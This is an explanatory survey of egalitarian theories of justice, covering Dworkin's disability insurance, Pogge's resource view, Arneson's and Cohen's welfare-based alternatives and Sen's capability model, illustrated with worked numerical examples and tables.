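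Suppose that A and B, with 50 units each, do not know which of them will need the wheelchair that costs 30, and each has an even chance. Without insurance, the one who needs it will have 20 units left for other things, and the other will have 50. Insurance that pays 30 to whoever needs the wheelchair costs each of them 15. If A turns out to need it, A pays 15 and receives 30, which leaves A with 65 units and B with 35. After A buys the wheelchair, both have 35 for everything else. Anyone who dislikes risk will prefer a certain 35 to an even chance of 20 or 50. Insurance therefore produces the same division, 65 and 35, as aiming to give A the same mobility and spending money as B.

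The results differ when help is very expensive. In a hypothetical society of 100 people with 50 units each, two people need a wheelchair and two others need constant care that costs 1,000 units per person. Full cover for the care would cost each person 20 units, and most people might buy less cover.

| Condition | Cost of full help | Cover people choose | Premium per person | Cost left uncovered |
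|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a wheelchair | 30 | 30 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Needs constant care | 1,000 | 400 | 8 | 600 |

The premiums exactly pay for the cover, since 100 people paying 8 units each provide 800 units, or 400 for each of the two who need care. On Dworkin's view, these two people have then received what equality requires. This lets him say when a society has done enough, which capability theorists find difficult. The blog post *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc* (2009) describes how he applied the same test to health care as a whole. Under this test, if people knew what every treatment costs and achieves, but nobody knew their own chances of falling ill, whatever they would choose to buy is just for their society.

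A capability theorist will reply that a person who needs 1,000 units of care and gets 400 is still badly off, even if society can't afford more. The cover also reflects what the average person would want. If most people care little about some ability, a person who depends on it gets little help. The notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023) raise this objection and a second, that nobody actually agreed to the policy. Dworkin has a reasonable answer to the second objection. He uses the imaginary purchase to calculate a fair tax, so he needn't claim that it binds anyone like a contract.

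Dworkin's insurance scheme may fail even his own envy test. Someone who can't work may receive a generous payout and still envy people who can, both for their earnings and for the company and self-respect that work often brings. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* suggests two replies. Dworkin might say that no payment could satisfy the envy test in such cases, or he might count shares as equal because everyone faced the same risks with the same chance to insure. The second reply judges equality by people's positions before they know their luck, so the envy may remain.

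Another difficulty is how people would decide how much cover to buy. *Egalitarianism, option luck*, a formal analysis of insurance and responsibility, concludes that Dworkin's scheme is "highly problematic". Sen's pleasure-wizard case can illustrate one problem. Suppose people have an even chance of being A or B, A gets half as much utility as B from any income, and everyone wants the highest expected utility. They will again choose the utilitarian division, with 20 units for A and 80 for B, so A, the disabled person, pays B.

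The example matters even though people need not maximise expected utility and few would buy a policy that pays them for being healthy. It uses the same odds and total income as the wheelchair example but produces the opposite result, and the only difference is what money can do for a disabled person. So anyone deciding how much cover is sensible must first consider how money affects people's welfare or capabilities, which a measure of resources was supposed to make unnecessary.

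Dworkin took up Sen's criticism in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). As Pogge notes, Dworkin recognised that his position was close to Sen's. Both use money and services to make up for differences in people's bodies and minds, but they disagree about how to set the amount. Dworkin called the idea that people should have equal capacities to achieve certain desirable states "barely coherent and certainly bizarre". That is a fair objection to a government trying to make everyone equally capable of happiness, but it has much less force against Sen's basic capabilities, such as moving about and having enough to eat. Dworkin and Sen might recommend the same policy on wheelchairs. They disagree about people whose disabilities others would not have insured against in full. Dworkin thinks such people have their fair share, while a capability theorist thinks they remain at a disadvantage that counts in judging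 the society.

### How much can a list of resources cover?

Pogge excludes health and ability from resources, as Rawls does, so his position is further from Sen's than Dworkin's is. He accuses Sen of comparing a sophisticated measure of capability with a crude measure of resources, such as income alone. For example, a job in Alaska that pays $910 a month is worse than the same job in San Diego at $900 if the extra clothing and heating cost more than $10. A defender of resources can subtract those extra costs from the pay. The same correction would help the tenant in the draughty flat.

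Pogge treats several of Sen's other examples in this way. A pregnant woman needs more food than other adults, but a measure of resources can include the needs of the child. Old people and schoolchildren need different things, but everyone who lives long enough will be both at different times, so it makes sense to compare whole lives. Many disabilities result from malnutrition, bad medical care or road accidents. Pogge thinks resource theorists have the stronger complaint here, because they can say that society owes compensation for harm its own institutions caused. Sen accepts part of this point, agreeing that a theory of justice should distinguish between someone whose freedom others have violated and someone who has lost the same capability through illness, and that capabilities alone don't show the difference.

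A society can also treat people unequally in how it arranges shared facilities. If traffic signals are visible but make no sound, Pogge thinks a just society might give blind people free guide dogs to make up for it. He describes the aim as equal treatment, not equal capability. Once the signals are also audible, justice may no longer require the dogs, even if blind people still find it harder to get around than sighted people do.

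To use this argument, however, someone has to notice that silent signals are worse for blind people. This becomes clear only from what people can do at a crossing, because a list of what the town has provided would show the same traffic lights for everyone. Pogge accepts that thinking about capabilities can help in choosing which resources to count, and that evidence of malnutrition may be a good reason to revise a poverty line. He denies only that the final measure should adjust each person's share to their body and mind. The two approaches differ much less than they appear to once resource theorists use capabilities in this way.

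The remaining disagreement is about natural differences for which society bears no responsibility. Sen's supporters say that people with such disadvantages did nothing to deserve them. Pogge replies that people without them did nothing to deserve a smaller share of resources, so each side's complaint assumes the measure of equality it is meant to support. His test case is a group of six people in a harsh environment, one of whom burns energy so fast that he needs 50 percent more food. Growing the extra food takes six hours a day, and the man demands as a matter of justice that all six, including himself, work one more hour each. Pogge doubts that the man has a right to this, but thinks that decent people would make sure he had enough to eat.

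He calls such help a duty of humanity or solidarity, and says the same about help for adults who could not meet their most basic needs in even the most inclusive society. He admits that these cases are weak points for his view. The duty may be strict, but no particular person has a right to demand that others fulfil it. Many people will find this hard to accept for someone who can't eat or wash without help. But a capability theorist who insists on raising the lowest level of capability as far as possible may have to approve almost unlimited spending on a few people for very small gains. A theory could avoid this by fixing the services each person can claim, but some people would then stay below the intended level of capability.

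### Does compensation rank people as inferior?

Pogge also objects to what a society has to say about people in order to compensate them. We can think of human variety as *horizontal*, with people different but none better endowed overall. One person has a good memory and another has musical talent, and there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. Pogge argues that a capability theorist has to think of variety as *vertical*. A claimant has to be worse endowed all things considered, according to society's official standard. Pointing to one limitation isn't enough, because the people who would pay have limitations too. Pogge imagines a state office sending letters that begin "Dear Naturally Disfavored". He adds that many disability groups reject this sort of label, partly because they fear it will influence other decisions, such as who receives scarce medical treatment.

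Anderson had earlier made a similar criticism of Dworkin. Pogge applies this criticism to Anderson, because she thinks the state should provide free wheelchairs and perhaps, where prejudice persists, plastic surgery for people whom others shun because of their looks. In her later defence of capabilities, Anderson argued that they are better than resources for identifying discrimination against disabled people.

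Pogge's objection is most convincing against a theory that gives each person a total score and pays those who score low. It is weaker against one that sets a separate minimum for each basic capability. Under such a theory, a person who asks for a wheelchair has to show only that they can't get around without one, even if they are the best mathematician in the country. Dworkin's insurers would likewise pay for a particular condition without assessing the person's other talents. It is also doubtful that Pogge's alternative is less humiliating, since people who receive help out of humanity rather than by right have to rely on others' goodwill.

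### What everyone can check

Rawls and Pogge share a concern with *publicity*, the requirement that everyone can understand a measure of justice and check how others apply it. Rawls wanted criteria that citizens could apply publicly and, if possible, easily. Pogge adds that a standard for designing institutions must be specific enough to tell officials how much each person should receive and who should pay. To use capabilities as that standard, people would have to agree on which capabilities to include, how to measure each one, how much each counts, and how far different natural gifts contribute to them. Pogge asks whether justice requires taxing able-bodied labourers to make the physicist Stephen Hawking more mobile, given his other gifts. Sen has said that people can often agree on some comparisons without agreeing on exact weights, but Pogge answers that a tax office needs an exact figure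 for everyone.

Pogge's discussion of pay shows how a lack of information can affect the choice of a measure. Many people think that hard work deserves a reward but natural talent doesn't. Pogge writes a worker's contribution as C = L × H × N, where L is hours worked, H is effort as a share of the worker's capacity, and N is natural ability. An employer who observes C and L can calculate H × N, but can't separate effort from ability. Someone who produces $20 worth of goods an hour might be working at half of a $40 capacity or a fifth of a $100 capacity. If pay depended on H alone, talented workers would also have a reason to hide their ability. A public rule therefore has to treat effort and talent alike, even if they are morally different. Pogge regards Rawls's measure, which compares people's income per hour worked, as a sensible compromise.

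Disability involves a similar conflict between publicity and sensitivity to personal differences. Anyone with the accounts can check whether A and B have equal incomes. To check whether they are equally mobile, an official would have to examine their bodies, their homes and the streets around them, and A and B might both dispute the result. A society could adopt a simpler rule, such as a free wheelchair for anyone who can't walk 50 metres. This rule is easy to understand, but it treats someone who can walk 49 metres very differently from someone who can walk 51. A more finely graded rule would be fairer to both of them, but it would require more examinations and leave more room for error and deceit.

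Publicity isn't always a reason to prefer measures of resources, though. It is often easier to find out whether a person can read or board a bus than how much a family business is worth, and Rawls admitted that measures of income and wealth are hard to devise. His own list also includes the social bases of self-respect, which financial records don't show. In the Sen and Williams volume, he avoided weighing them against money by using a simplified version of his principle that counts only income and wealth. Publicity is therefore a reason to prefer simple measures, whether of resources or of what people can do. Approval rates are also simple in this way, since an auditor can check them without knowing what a loan did for any borrower.

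Rawls expected a public measure to match people's sense of justice only closely enough for them to go on cooperating willingly. But it also matters whom the mismatch harms. Mistakes may affect anybody if officials assess everyone's capabilities in detail, but if they compare only incomes, the mistakes always harm people who, like A, need more than others to do the same things.

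## Should equality be measured by welfare?

People want incomes, vans and wheelchairs mostly because these things make their lives go better. An egalitarian might therefore compare lives directly and equalise welfare. By Dworkin's definition, which the philosopher Arneson quotes in *Dworkin versus equality of welfare*, a society that follows this ideal moves resources between people "until no further transfer would leave them more equal in welfare". Dworkin argued against the ideal in "Equality of Welfare" (1981), the companion to his essay about the island auction.

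Welfare can mean either enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. The two main objections to equal welfare apply to both senses, because in each a person's welfare can rise or fall while their resources stay the same. Cohen points out that people can satisfy more of their preferences by acquiring some that are easier to satisfy.

### Expensive tastes

An egalitarian can exclude the bigot's pleasure in discrimination by counting only inoffensive welfare. Expensive tastes are a harder problem, because there is nothing wrong with liking claret. Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who trains himself to like old claret and plovers' eggs, and then needs them to reach an ordinary level of welfare.

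Suppose Louis and a neighbour each have 50 units of income, and each gets one unit of welfare from every unit of income. Louis then decides to change his tastes, and afterwards a unit of income gives him only half a unit of welfare. To make their welfare equal again, a government would have to raise Louis's income to about 67 units and cut the neighbour's to about 33. Both would then have a welfare of about 33, and the neighbour would have lost a third of their income because of Louis's decision.

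Cohen similarly compares two people who both need twice the usual resources. One shops at an expensive store because he can't be bothered to walk to the market, and the other needs kidney dialysis. Someone who wants equal welfare has to subsidise both. Cohen thinks making others pay for the shopper exploits them, so egalitarians themselves should object to it. Many cases fall in between. For instance, it is hard to know whether a grumpy person who needs a lot of money to cheer up is at fault or unlucky.

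Dworkin thought that anyone who refuses to subsidise Louis has already accepted equality of resources. They refuse because the subsidy would give Louis more than his fair share. If a fair share were whatever brought him up to the same welfare as others, the subsidy would be part of it. Dworkin concluded that they must be thinking of a fair share as an amount of resources.

### Adapted preferences

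*Adapted preferences* can make people with very little look well off. A farm worker who has gone short of food since childhood may have stopped wanting more than one meal a day. If she gets that meal and enjoys it, she has high welfare on both readings. Expensive tastes can have the opposite effect, so a surgeon who has plenty but longs for a second house and can't afford it may have lower welfare than the farm worker. A government that equalised welfare would then have to take money from the farm worker and give it to the surgeon.

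Cohen notes that Sen only hinted at this argument in his 1979 lecture and set it out in later work. The argument goes further than the lecture's example of a contented disabled person, who may have been born cheerful. The farm worker is content because she has been deprived for so long. Measures of welfare are therefore least reliable for the people whose deprivation has lasted longest, and a government could raise measured welfare by persuading poor people to hope for less.

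Modest wants aren't always a sign of deprivation, though. A monk may also eat one meal a day and want no more, and few people would say that he is badly off. Anyone who defends welfare as the measure of equality needs some way to tell the monk from the farm worker. One possibility is to ask what each would want if they knew more and had thought carefully.

### Equal opportunity for welfare

Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, argues that Dworkin overlooked an alternative, that shares could be fair when they give people equal opportunities for welfare. On this view, Louis has no claim to more, because he had as good a chance of an ordinary life as his neighbour and used it to develop a costly taste. The same applies to someone who loses a fortune in a bet, or who gives up comfort to campaign for whales. Arneson denies only that others must compensate these people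 for their lost welfare, and doesn't criticise their choices.

Arneson also objects that Dworkin's comparison was unfair. In the island auction, survivors start with equal shares and then live with the results of their choices, so Dworkin was in effect defending equal opportunity for resources. But he compared it with a rule that keeps everyone's welfare equal whatever they do, when he should have compared it with equal opportunity for welfare.

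Arneson defines welfare as the satisfaction of self-interested preferences, which excludes a campaigner's wish to save the whales. The preferences that count are those people would have if they thought calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. But people may resist changing what they want. Someone who would prefer poetry after ideal reflection may be so attached to cheap wine that a book of poems would be a poor gift. Arneson calls the preference for poetry "first-best". He calls the preference for wine "second-best" because it takes into account how hard it would be to change the person's preferences. He uses second-best preferences to measure opportunity.

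This helps with some adapted preferences, since the farm worker might want more food if she knew what a full diet would do for her. But a lifetime of hunger may have fixed her wants so firmly that even her second-best preferences are modest, in which case she would still count as well off.

Arneson compares people's opportunities by picturing the choices facing each person at the start of adulthood as a decision tree. The first branches are the actions open to the person. Each action leads to possible outcomes with certain probabilities, and each outcome leads to further choices, so every route through the tree is a possible life. Arneson then adds up the preference satisfaction the person can expect from each life. Two people have equivalent trees if their best courses of action have the same expected welfare, their second-best courses do too, and so on.

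In a much simplified example, two school-leavers, Nadia and Tom, have three possible plans each.

| Plan | Nadia's expected welfare | Tom's expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 60 (an even chance of 80 or 40) | 60 (certain) |
| Second-best | 50 | 50 |
| Worst | 30 | 10 |

Nadia's and Tom's first two plans match, but Tom would suffer more from a bad choice, so their decision trees are not equivalent. In a 1995 postscript, Arneson restated the idea more simply and compared only what people could expect if they chose prudently. On that version, Nadia and Tom have equal opportunities as long as it is reasonable to expect each to choose the best plan.

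People with equivalent trees may still differ in how well they can use them. The best plan might depend on a calculation that Nadia finds easy and Tom can't do, or on resisting a temptation that hardly affects her. Arneson therefore requires people's options to be "effectively equivalent". Nadia and Tom meet this requirement if they have equivalent trees and are equally good at choosing, or if Tom has better options that exactly make up for his difficulty. Equivalent trees are also enough if Tom is responsible for choosing badly. Arneson mentions guardrails at cliff edges and compulsory pension saving as ways to help people who are less prudent by nature.

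No government could draw such a tree for every citizen, and few people would want one to try. Cohen imagines an official from the "Ministry of Equality" coming to the door to ask whether you are unusually happy today. Both philosophers treat this as a practical difficulty, which may be a good reason to measure incomes instead but doesn't show that incomes are what matters. Arneson suggests a test for people who aren't sure whether they care about income or welfare. Suppose we learned that income was a much worse guide to people's prospects for welfare than we had thought, and that a better guide was available. Someone who would then want to switch was using income only as a stand-in for welfare.

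### Access to advantage

Cohen agrees with Arneson about Louis, but thinks welfare is too narrow a measure. He proposes *equal access to advantage*. Advantage includes both welfare and resources, and people have access to it only if they have both the opportunity and the personal capacity to get it. He aims to remove involuntary disadvantages, meaning those that don't reflect a person's choices. Four people illustrate how his proposal differs from the other two views as he understands them.

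| Should this person get extra help? | Equal resources (Dworkin) | Equal opportunity for welfare (Arneson) | Equal access to advantage (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis, who cultivated a costly taste | No | No | No |
| Someone very cheerful who can't walk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone whose arms work well but hurt after use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paul, who can't help having a costly hobby | No | Yes | Yes |

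Cohen thinks egalitarians would offer the cheerful person a wheelchair without first asking about their chances of happiness. The man with painful arms can move them better than most people, but he suffers badly afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. Cohen argues that someone who compensates people only for missing resources has no reason to buy it for him, since he does not lack physical power. A defender of resources might answer that he lacks the capacity to move his arms without pain. Cohen accepts this description but replies that anyone who has to mention the pain to explain the man's claim is already counting welfare. He adds that arthritis, which makes movement both difficult and painful, raises the same problem in real life.

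Paul loves photography, which he can't afford, while his neighbour Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred does, so he has no reason to envy Fred's resources, and their shares pass the auction's envy test. But Paul hates fishing and can't help it, and his life is much less pleasant as a result. Cohen would subsidise Paul's photography, much as towns subsidise leisure centres.

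Dworkin held that people should be responsible for their preferences, but that society should compensate them for shortages of resources. Cohen wants to draw the line between choice and luck instead. Some preferences, like Paul's, result from luck, and some shortages of resources result from choice, as when someone recklessly neglects to develop a skill. Cohen argues that Dworkin's line looks plausible only because we tend to assume that people choose their preferences. Dworkin's insurance scheme supports this reading, since people insure against bad luck and not against their own decisions. When Cohen asked about people who are naturally gloomy, Dworkin suggested finding out whether they would have insured against it. Cohen replied that people might equally have insured against having expensive tastes.

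Dworkin made an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treated as handicaps. Cohen thinks this exception is too narrow. Someone who loves music that is expensive to perform probably doesn't want to lose the taste and only wishes the music cost less. Arneson gives the example of two poor tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses peyote in its ceremonies and the other uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote suddenly rises, the first tribe can reasonably ask for more money without disowning its religion.

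Religion also provides the best counterexample to Cohen's original proposal. Scanlon described someone whose faith makes them feel guilty. Most people don't choose the religion they grow up in, so the guilt looks like an involuntary disadvantage. But it would be odd to compensate the believer for it, since they think the guilt is right. Cohen responded by adding the condition that people have a claim to compensation only if they would also choose not to suffer the disadvantage. The believer would not choose to be free of guilt, while the music lover would be glad of cheaper tickets. The condition handles both cases, but it weakens the simple contrast between choice and luck, since the believer's guilt is neither chosen nor, on Cohen's view, bad luck.

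A more general worry is that nobody may be responsible for anything. Arneson accepts that if determinism is true and rules out responsibility, equal opportunity for welfare is no different from equal welfare. Cohen says that egalitarians may be "up to our necks in the free will problem", but that this is no reason to give up the argument. He also thinks that choices can be more or less genuine. For example, someone who knew more about the likely cost of a taste when they took it up has less reason to complain about that cost now. This makes the problem less severe, but someone still has to decide how much of a person's situation to put down to choice.

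Rawls has a related difficulty. He held people responsible for their tastes but doubted that society could reward effort, because natural gifts influence how hard people try and nobody can separate the two. Cohen asks why people should get no reward for effort they are partly responsible for, if they must bear the whole cost of tastes that are also only partly their responsibility.

Another of Dworkin's characters, Jude, is a problem for all three views. Jude had very simple tastes until he read Hemingway and developed a passion for bullfights. Suppose most people need 50 units of income for an average level of welfare, and Jude used to need 20 and now needs 35. Under equal opportunity for welfare he should get only 20, because he chose the new taste. Under equal resources he should get 50. Cohen sees no injustice in giving him 35, which leaves him with average welfare and fewer resources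 than other people. But Cohen admits he is uncomfortable with reaching this answer, because it depends on a mixed idea of advantage that he can't define systematically. He gives no rule for how much welfare makes up for a given shortage of resources.

### Capability and midfare

Cohen's access to advantage seems close to Sen's capability, since both concern what people can have or do as well as what they end up with. Cohen thinks Sen was right to look at something between goods and utility, such as how well nourished a person is. Neither a list of someone's food nor their enjoyment of it shows this. But Cohen argues that Sen used "capability" for two different things. In some passages of the lecture it means what a person is able to do, and in others it means everything that goods do for people apart from the pleasure or satisfaction they bring.

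In *Equality of What? On Welfare, Goods and Capabilities* (1990), Cohen named this wider category *midfare*, because it lies midway between goods and welfare. Goods can give people abilities that they then use to reach a valuable state. A bicycle, for example, enables someone who can ride it to get to work on time. But goods can also benefit people who do nothing. A baby whose parents feed it becomes well nourished without exercising any ability, and a family is healthier if someone drains the swamp where mosquitoes breed. These benefits are midfare, but Cohen thought it misleading to call them capabilities. He suspected Sen of an overly athletic picture of people, in which a good life consists of being active.

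Sen replied in "Capability and Well-Being" (1993). His theory already covers states such as being well nourished, because these are functionings, and functionings need not involve any activity. He also defended a broad idea of freedom. If a public programme eliminates malaria in a region, residents are freer to live as they would choose, even though they have done nothing and control nothing, because they would choose to live without malaria. He thought society should be concerned with responsible adults' freedom to achieve functionings, a freedom they may choose not to use.

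The reply works well for adults. A tenant who likes a cold bedroom may sleep at the same temperature as one who can't pay for heating. Only the second has a complaint, but a record of their midfare might not distinguish them. The reply works less well for the baby, who has no view about its diet, so calling its nourishment a freedom adds little to saying that it is well fed. Sen can measure the baby's functionings instead of its capabilities, but that concedes Cohen's main point, that capabilities aren't the only thing to consider between goods and utility.

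### How far apart are utility and capability?

The philosopher L. W. Sumner argued in "Utility and Capability" (2006) that Sen exaggerated his distance from utilitarians such as Mill. Both theories have a subjective and an objective version. Capabilities might be valuable because the person values them, or regardless of what the person thinks. Happiness might be a feeling of satisfaction, or it might partly consist in using one's higher faculties, as Mill sometimes suggested. Sumner found only slight differences between the two subjective versions, and between the two objective ones. He also thought that Sen and Mill had different purposes, so their theories aren't really rivals.

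A utilitarian could use Mill's distinction between happiness and contentment to answer the problem of adapted preferences. The farm worker may be content with one meal a day, but she isn't happy in Mill's sense if hunger has stunted her life. Sumner's comparison is less helpful to someone who measures welfare by asking people how satisfied they are, because that person is using the subjective version of utility, which Sen criticized.

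Arneson accepts Sen's case against primary goods and agrees that equality concerns what people are able to achieve, but he disagrees about who decides what is valuable. People have countless capabilities, including the ability to eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk, and most of these don't matter to them. Arneson doubts that anyone can pick out the important ones except by asking what people would prefer after ideal reflection. He argues that to call a capability good for someone who would place no value on it even after such reflection, we would need a theory of what makes a life good whatever the person wants, and he thinks nobody has successfully defended one. Yet he concedes in a note that his own view may need part of such a theory, because it requires an account of healthy preference formation that doesn't rest on preferences. He would need the same account to explain what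 is wrong with the farm worker's modest wants.

Cohen concedes more, accepting that disability calls for help whether or not it makes people unhappy, and that people's own rankings can't settle how strong their claims are. In Scanlon's example, a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Others have a weaker reason to help him build it than to help him eat, even if the monument matters just as much to him. Someone therefore has to judge which advantages are important and how they compare, and Cohen says he has no systematic way to do this.

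## What is a capability, and can it be measured?

Cohen complained that Sen used "capability" both for what people are able to do and for everything that goods do for them. Sen had already given these two ideas separate symbols in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). *Functionings and Capabilities* (Basu and López-Calva, 2002) sets out Sen's model, which goes from a person's goods to the lives open to that person.

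### From a bicycle to a capability set

Suppose Ines and Karl own identical bicycles. Sen writes a person's goods as a list of quantities, x, which here contains one bicycle. A function c turns goods into *characteristics*, useful properties that don't depend on who owns the goods, such as a bicycle's gearing and the load it can carry. The idea of characteristics came from the economists Gorman and Lancaster, but Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, found a similar idea in the work of the mathematician Joseph Louis Lagrange. Lagrange converted all meat into equivalent amounts of beef and all drinks into wine.

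Up to this point Ines and Karl are equal, but they differ in what they can do with the characteristics. Sen calls a way of turning characteristics into functionings a "utilization function", f. Each person has a set F of feasible utilization functions and chooses one. The result, b = f(c(x)), lists everything the person manages to do or be.

Ines has healthy legs and Karl has a damaged knee. To keep the lists short, the table includes only two functionings: how far each person gets in half an hour and how comfortable they are on a scale from 0 to 10.

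| Choice | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Rides the bicycle | 8 km, comfort 10 | 3 km, comfort 4 |
| Leaves it at home and walks | 2 km, comfort 10 | 1 km, comfort 9 |
| Exchanges it for a bus pass | 6 km, comfort 10 | 6 km, comfort 9 |

With the bicycle alone, each of them can reach the combinations in the first two rows. But people can often exchange what they have for something else. Sen uses X for all the bundles of goods a person could command, and if Ines and Karl can each swap the bicycle for a bus pass, the third row is open to them too. The *capability set*, Q, contains all three rows:

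Q = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }

Q holds every combination of functionings that the person could reach by choosing some available goods and some feasible way of using them. It has to hold combinations because people can't always have two good things together. If the town cancels the bus, Karl can still travel 3 km or have a comfort of 9, but not both on the same trip. An official who asked about distance and comfort separately would miss this conflict.

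Conversion factors enter the model through F. Karl's knee is a personal factor. A steep hill would be an environmental one, and a custom against women cycling would be a social one, affecting only Ines. Sen gives a case where a personal factor reverses the ranking by income. One poor man earns and eats more than another, but he has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, so he is more undernourished. Sen thinks it obvious that this man has the lower standard of living.

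Social factors help to explain why poverty lines are higher in rich countries. Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a day-labourer in the Europe of his time would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in both cases, but achieving it took more goods in Smith's Europe. In 1984 a British minister, Rhodes Boyson, mocked the idea of relative poverty by pointing out that people on the American poverty line earned more than 50 times the average Indian income. Sen replied that someone in a richer society may need a higher income to reach the same level of capability, for example to entertain friends or follow what others are talking about.

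### Fasting and starving

The model describes both the combination b that a person ends up with and the set Q it came from. Sen's best-known argument for looking at Q compares two equally undernourished people. One is too poor to buy food, while the other has plenty of money but is fasting for religious reasons, so only the poor person lacks the option of eating well.

Walby (2012), in *Sen and the Measurement of Justice and Capabilities*, calls this a poor example. She argues that affluent people who fast for a few days stay healthy and famine victims don't, so the outcomes differ and there is no need to mention choice. She is right about short fasts. But a hunger striker may be as ill after several weeks as someone who has had no food, and most people would still want to know whether food was available before deciding what others owed that person.

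Sen also considers someone who can choose between four ways of life and picks A. If the other three become unavailable, the person lives exactly as before, but Sen thinks it reasonable to say that they have lost something. One way to record the loss is to describe functionings more finely, so that choosing A when B is available is a different "refined" functioning from doing A when there is no alternative. Fasting is then a different achievement from starving, because the person who fasts could have eaten.

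Basu and López-Calva show that an analyst can't do without the capability set by adding "choosing" to the list of functionings and looking only at achievements. The analyst can score nourishment on its own, but describing how much choice a person had means listing the other combinations of functionings that person could have chosen, which requires the capability set. Basu and López-Calva conclude that a full assessment needs both the set and the option taken from it.

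### Which capabilities count?

A person can do or be countless things, so anyone who measures capability has to select some of them. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed her own version of the capability approach, lists ten capabilities. She derives the list from the idea of human dignity and wants national constitutions to guarantee everyone a threshold level of each.

| Capability | What it includes |
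|---|---|
| Life | Not dying prematurely |
| Bodily health | Good health, reproductive health and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Moving about freely, safety from assault, opportunities for sexual satisfaction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Education, freedom of expression and religion |
| Emotions | Being able to form attachments |
| Practical reason | Being able to reflect on how to live |
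| Affiliation | Living with others and receiving respect, whatever one's race or sex |
| Other species | Living successfully alongside them |
| Play | Being able to play |
| Control over one's surroundings | Political participation, property and decent employment |

Sen does not object to lists of capabilities made for a particular purpose, and his own basic capabilities are close to such a list. He rejects "one predetermined canonical list" that comes from theory alone, because it gives the people concerned no say in what it includes and why. He wants them to decide through public discussion and democratic procedures. He expects little disagreement about the worst deprivations, since nearly everyone would include nutrition, shelter and avoiding an early death.

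Each position has a weakness that the other avoids. Nussbaum needs to explain why she chose these ten capabilities and not others, and her items are so general that a government could claim to satisfy many of them while doing very little. Sen's openness has a political drawback. Walby observes that official bodies have cited him in support of different lists, although by his own account no particular list can follow from his approach. Public discussion is also vulnerable to adapted preferences, because the farm worker who no longer hopes for a second meal may not ask for one at a meeting.

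People do not necessarily describe a good life in terms of capabilities, either. In *Sen's Capability Approach and the Many Spaces of Human Well-being*, Clark surveyed ordinary South Africans about what they regard as a good life. Their answers overlapped with happiness and the possession of resources. Clark supports the capability approach but concludes that the lines between goods, functionings and utility are less firm than Sen implies. A society that drew up its list democratically might well include income and contentment.

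### How much does each one count?

Once there is a list, some comparisons need no weights. If one life is better than another in some respect on the list and no worse in any, it is better overall. Sen calls this the dominance ordering. By this ordering Ines has the better capability set, since her bicycle ride is better in both distance and comfort than any of Karl's options. The ordering will often be enough to compare the very rich with the very poor, but it cannot rank two lives when each is better than the other in some respect.

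*Sen on well-being* (2011) explains that a person's functionings are qualitatively different things, which only what Sen calls a valuation function can combine into a single number. The function could express the person's own values or the standards of their society. Sen thinks both are legitimate but suited to different questions. Social standards are more useful for counting the poor, and he cites a survey by Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley in which British people largely agreed on what everyone needs. Using either kind of valuation is different from asking how happy people are, because someone can value a thing highly and have learnt to be content without it.

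The function doesn't have to be exact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of four people who value a unit of literacy at a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of a unit of health. All four prefer two units of health and one of literacy to one of health and two of literacy. They would also accept a programme that reduced health by one unit and raised literacy by six, since six units of literacy are worth at least 1.2 units of health to each of them. They would disagree about a programme that raised literacy by only three. A range of weights therefore settles more cases than dominance does, and a narrow range settles more than a wide one, but a range would still be too vague for Pogge's tax office.

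Sometimes it is better not to combine the figures. In his 1985 lectures Sen compared China and India. According to the World Bank reports of the time, life expectancy was 67 years in China and 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians. But China had suffered a major famine in 1959–61, and its citizens had less access to news. A reader learns more from these facts side by side than from any total. The income figures seemed more precise but were misleading. Taken together, they implied that India had been 54 percent richer per head than China in 1960. Sen dismissed this as nonsense and asked why economists should reject "being vaguely right in favour of being precisely wrong".

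Baujard and Gilardone (2015), in *Sen is not a capability theorist*, argue that the standard reading of Sen, on which he simply replaces utility with capability, is a more basic mistake. In their view, anyone who reads him this way and judges a society by adding up people's capabilities keeps the form of welfarism and changes only what is added up.

### How can anyone rank sets of options?

Weights give a value to one combination of functionings, but a capability set contains many. Counting the options is the simplest way to rank sets, but it works poorly because ten slightly different ways of walking to work offer less choice than one way of walking and one of cycling. Sen adds that the quality of the options matters too. If x is a better life than y, then having only x is in an important sense better than having only y, even though each set has one option.

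*On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) compares several methods for addressing the problem and proposes another. One of its examples has three capability sets and two functionings. The names used below and the choice of mobility and health as the functionings are not from the paper.

- Ana has one option, with 10 for mobility and 3 for health.
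- Ben has eight, running from (1, 8) through (2, 7) and so on to (8, 1).
- Cleo has two, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

The value of an option is the sum of its two scores. Someone who cares only about results will rank the sets by their best option, while someone who cares only about variety might rank them by the lowest value at which some combination is out of reach. Ana can't have a health score above 3 even if she gives up all her mobility, so her set gets a 3 on the second measure.

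The other methods use a graph with mobility on one axis and health on the other. For each person, shade every point that is no better in either respect than something they can reach. Ana's region is a rectangle 10 wide and 3 high, with an area of 30. Fayard and colleagues don't give all points in the region equal importance. They add up φ(v) over the whole region, where v is the value of a point and φ describes how much more the person cares about high-value points than low-value ones:

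Φ(A) = ∫ φ(v(a)) da, over the shaded region of set A

| Method | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 8 | 2 | Ben |
| Best option | 13 | 9 | 12 | Ana |
| Lowest value with a combination out of reach | 3 | 8 | 5 | Ben |
| Area (φ constant) | 30 | 36 | 35 | Ben |
| φ(v) = v | 195 | 204 | 210 | Cleo |
| φ(v) = v² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 | Ana |

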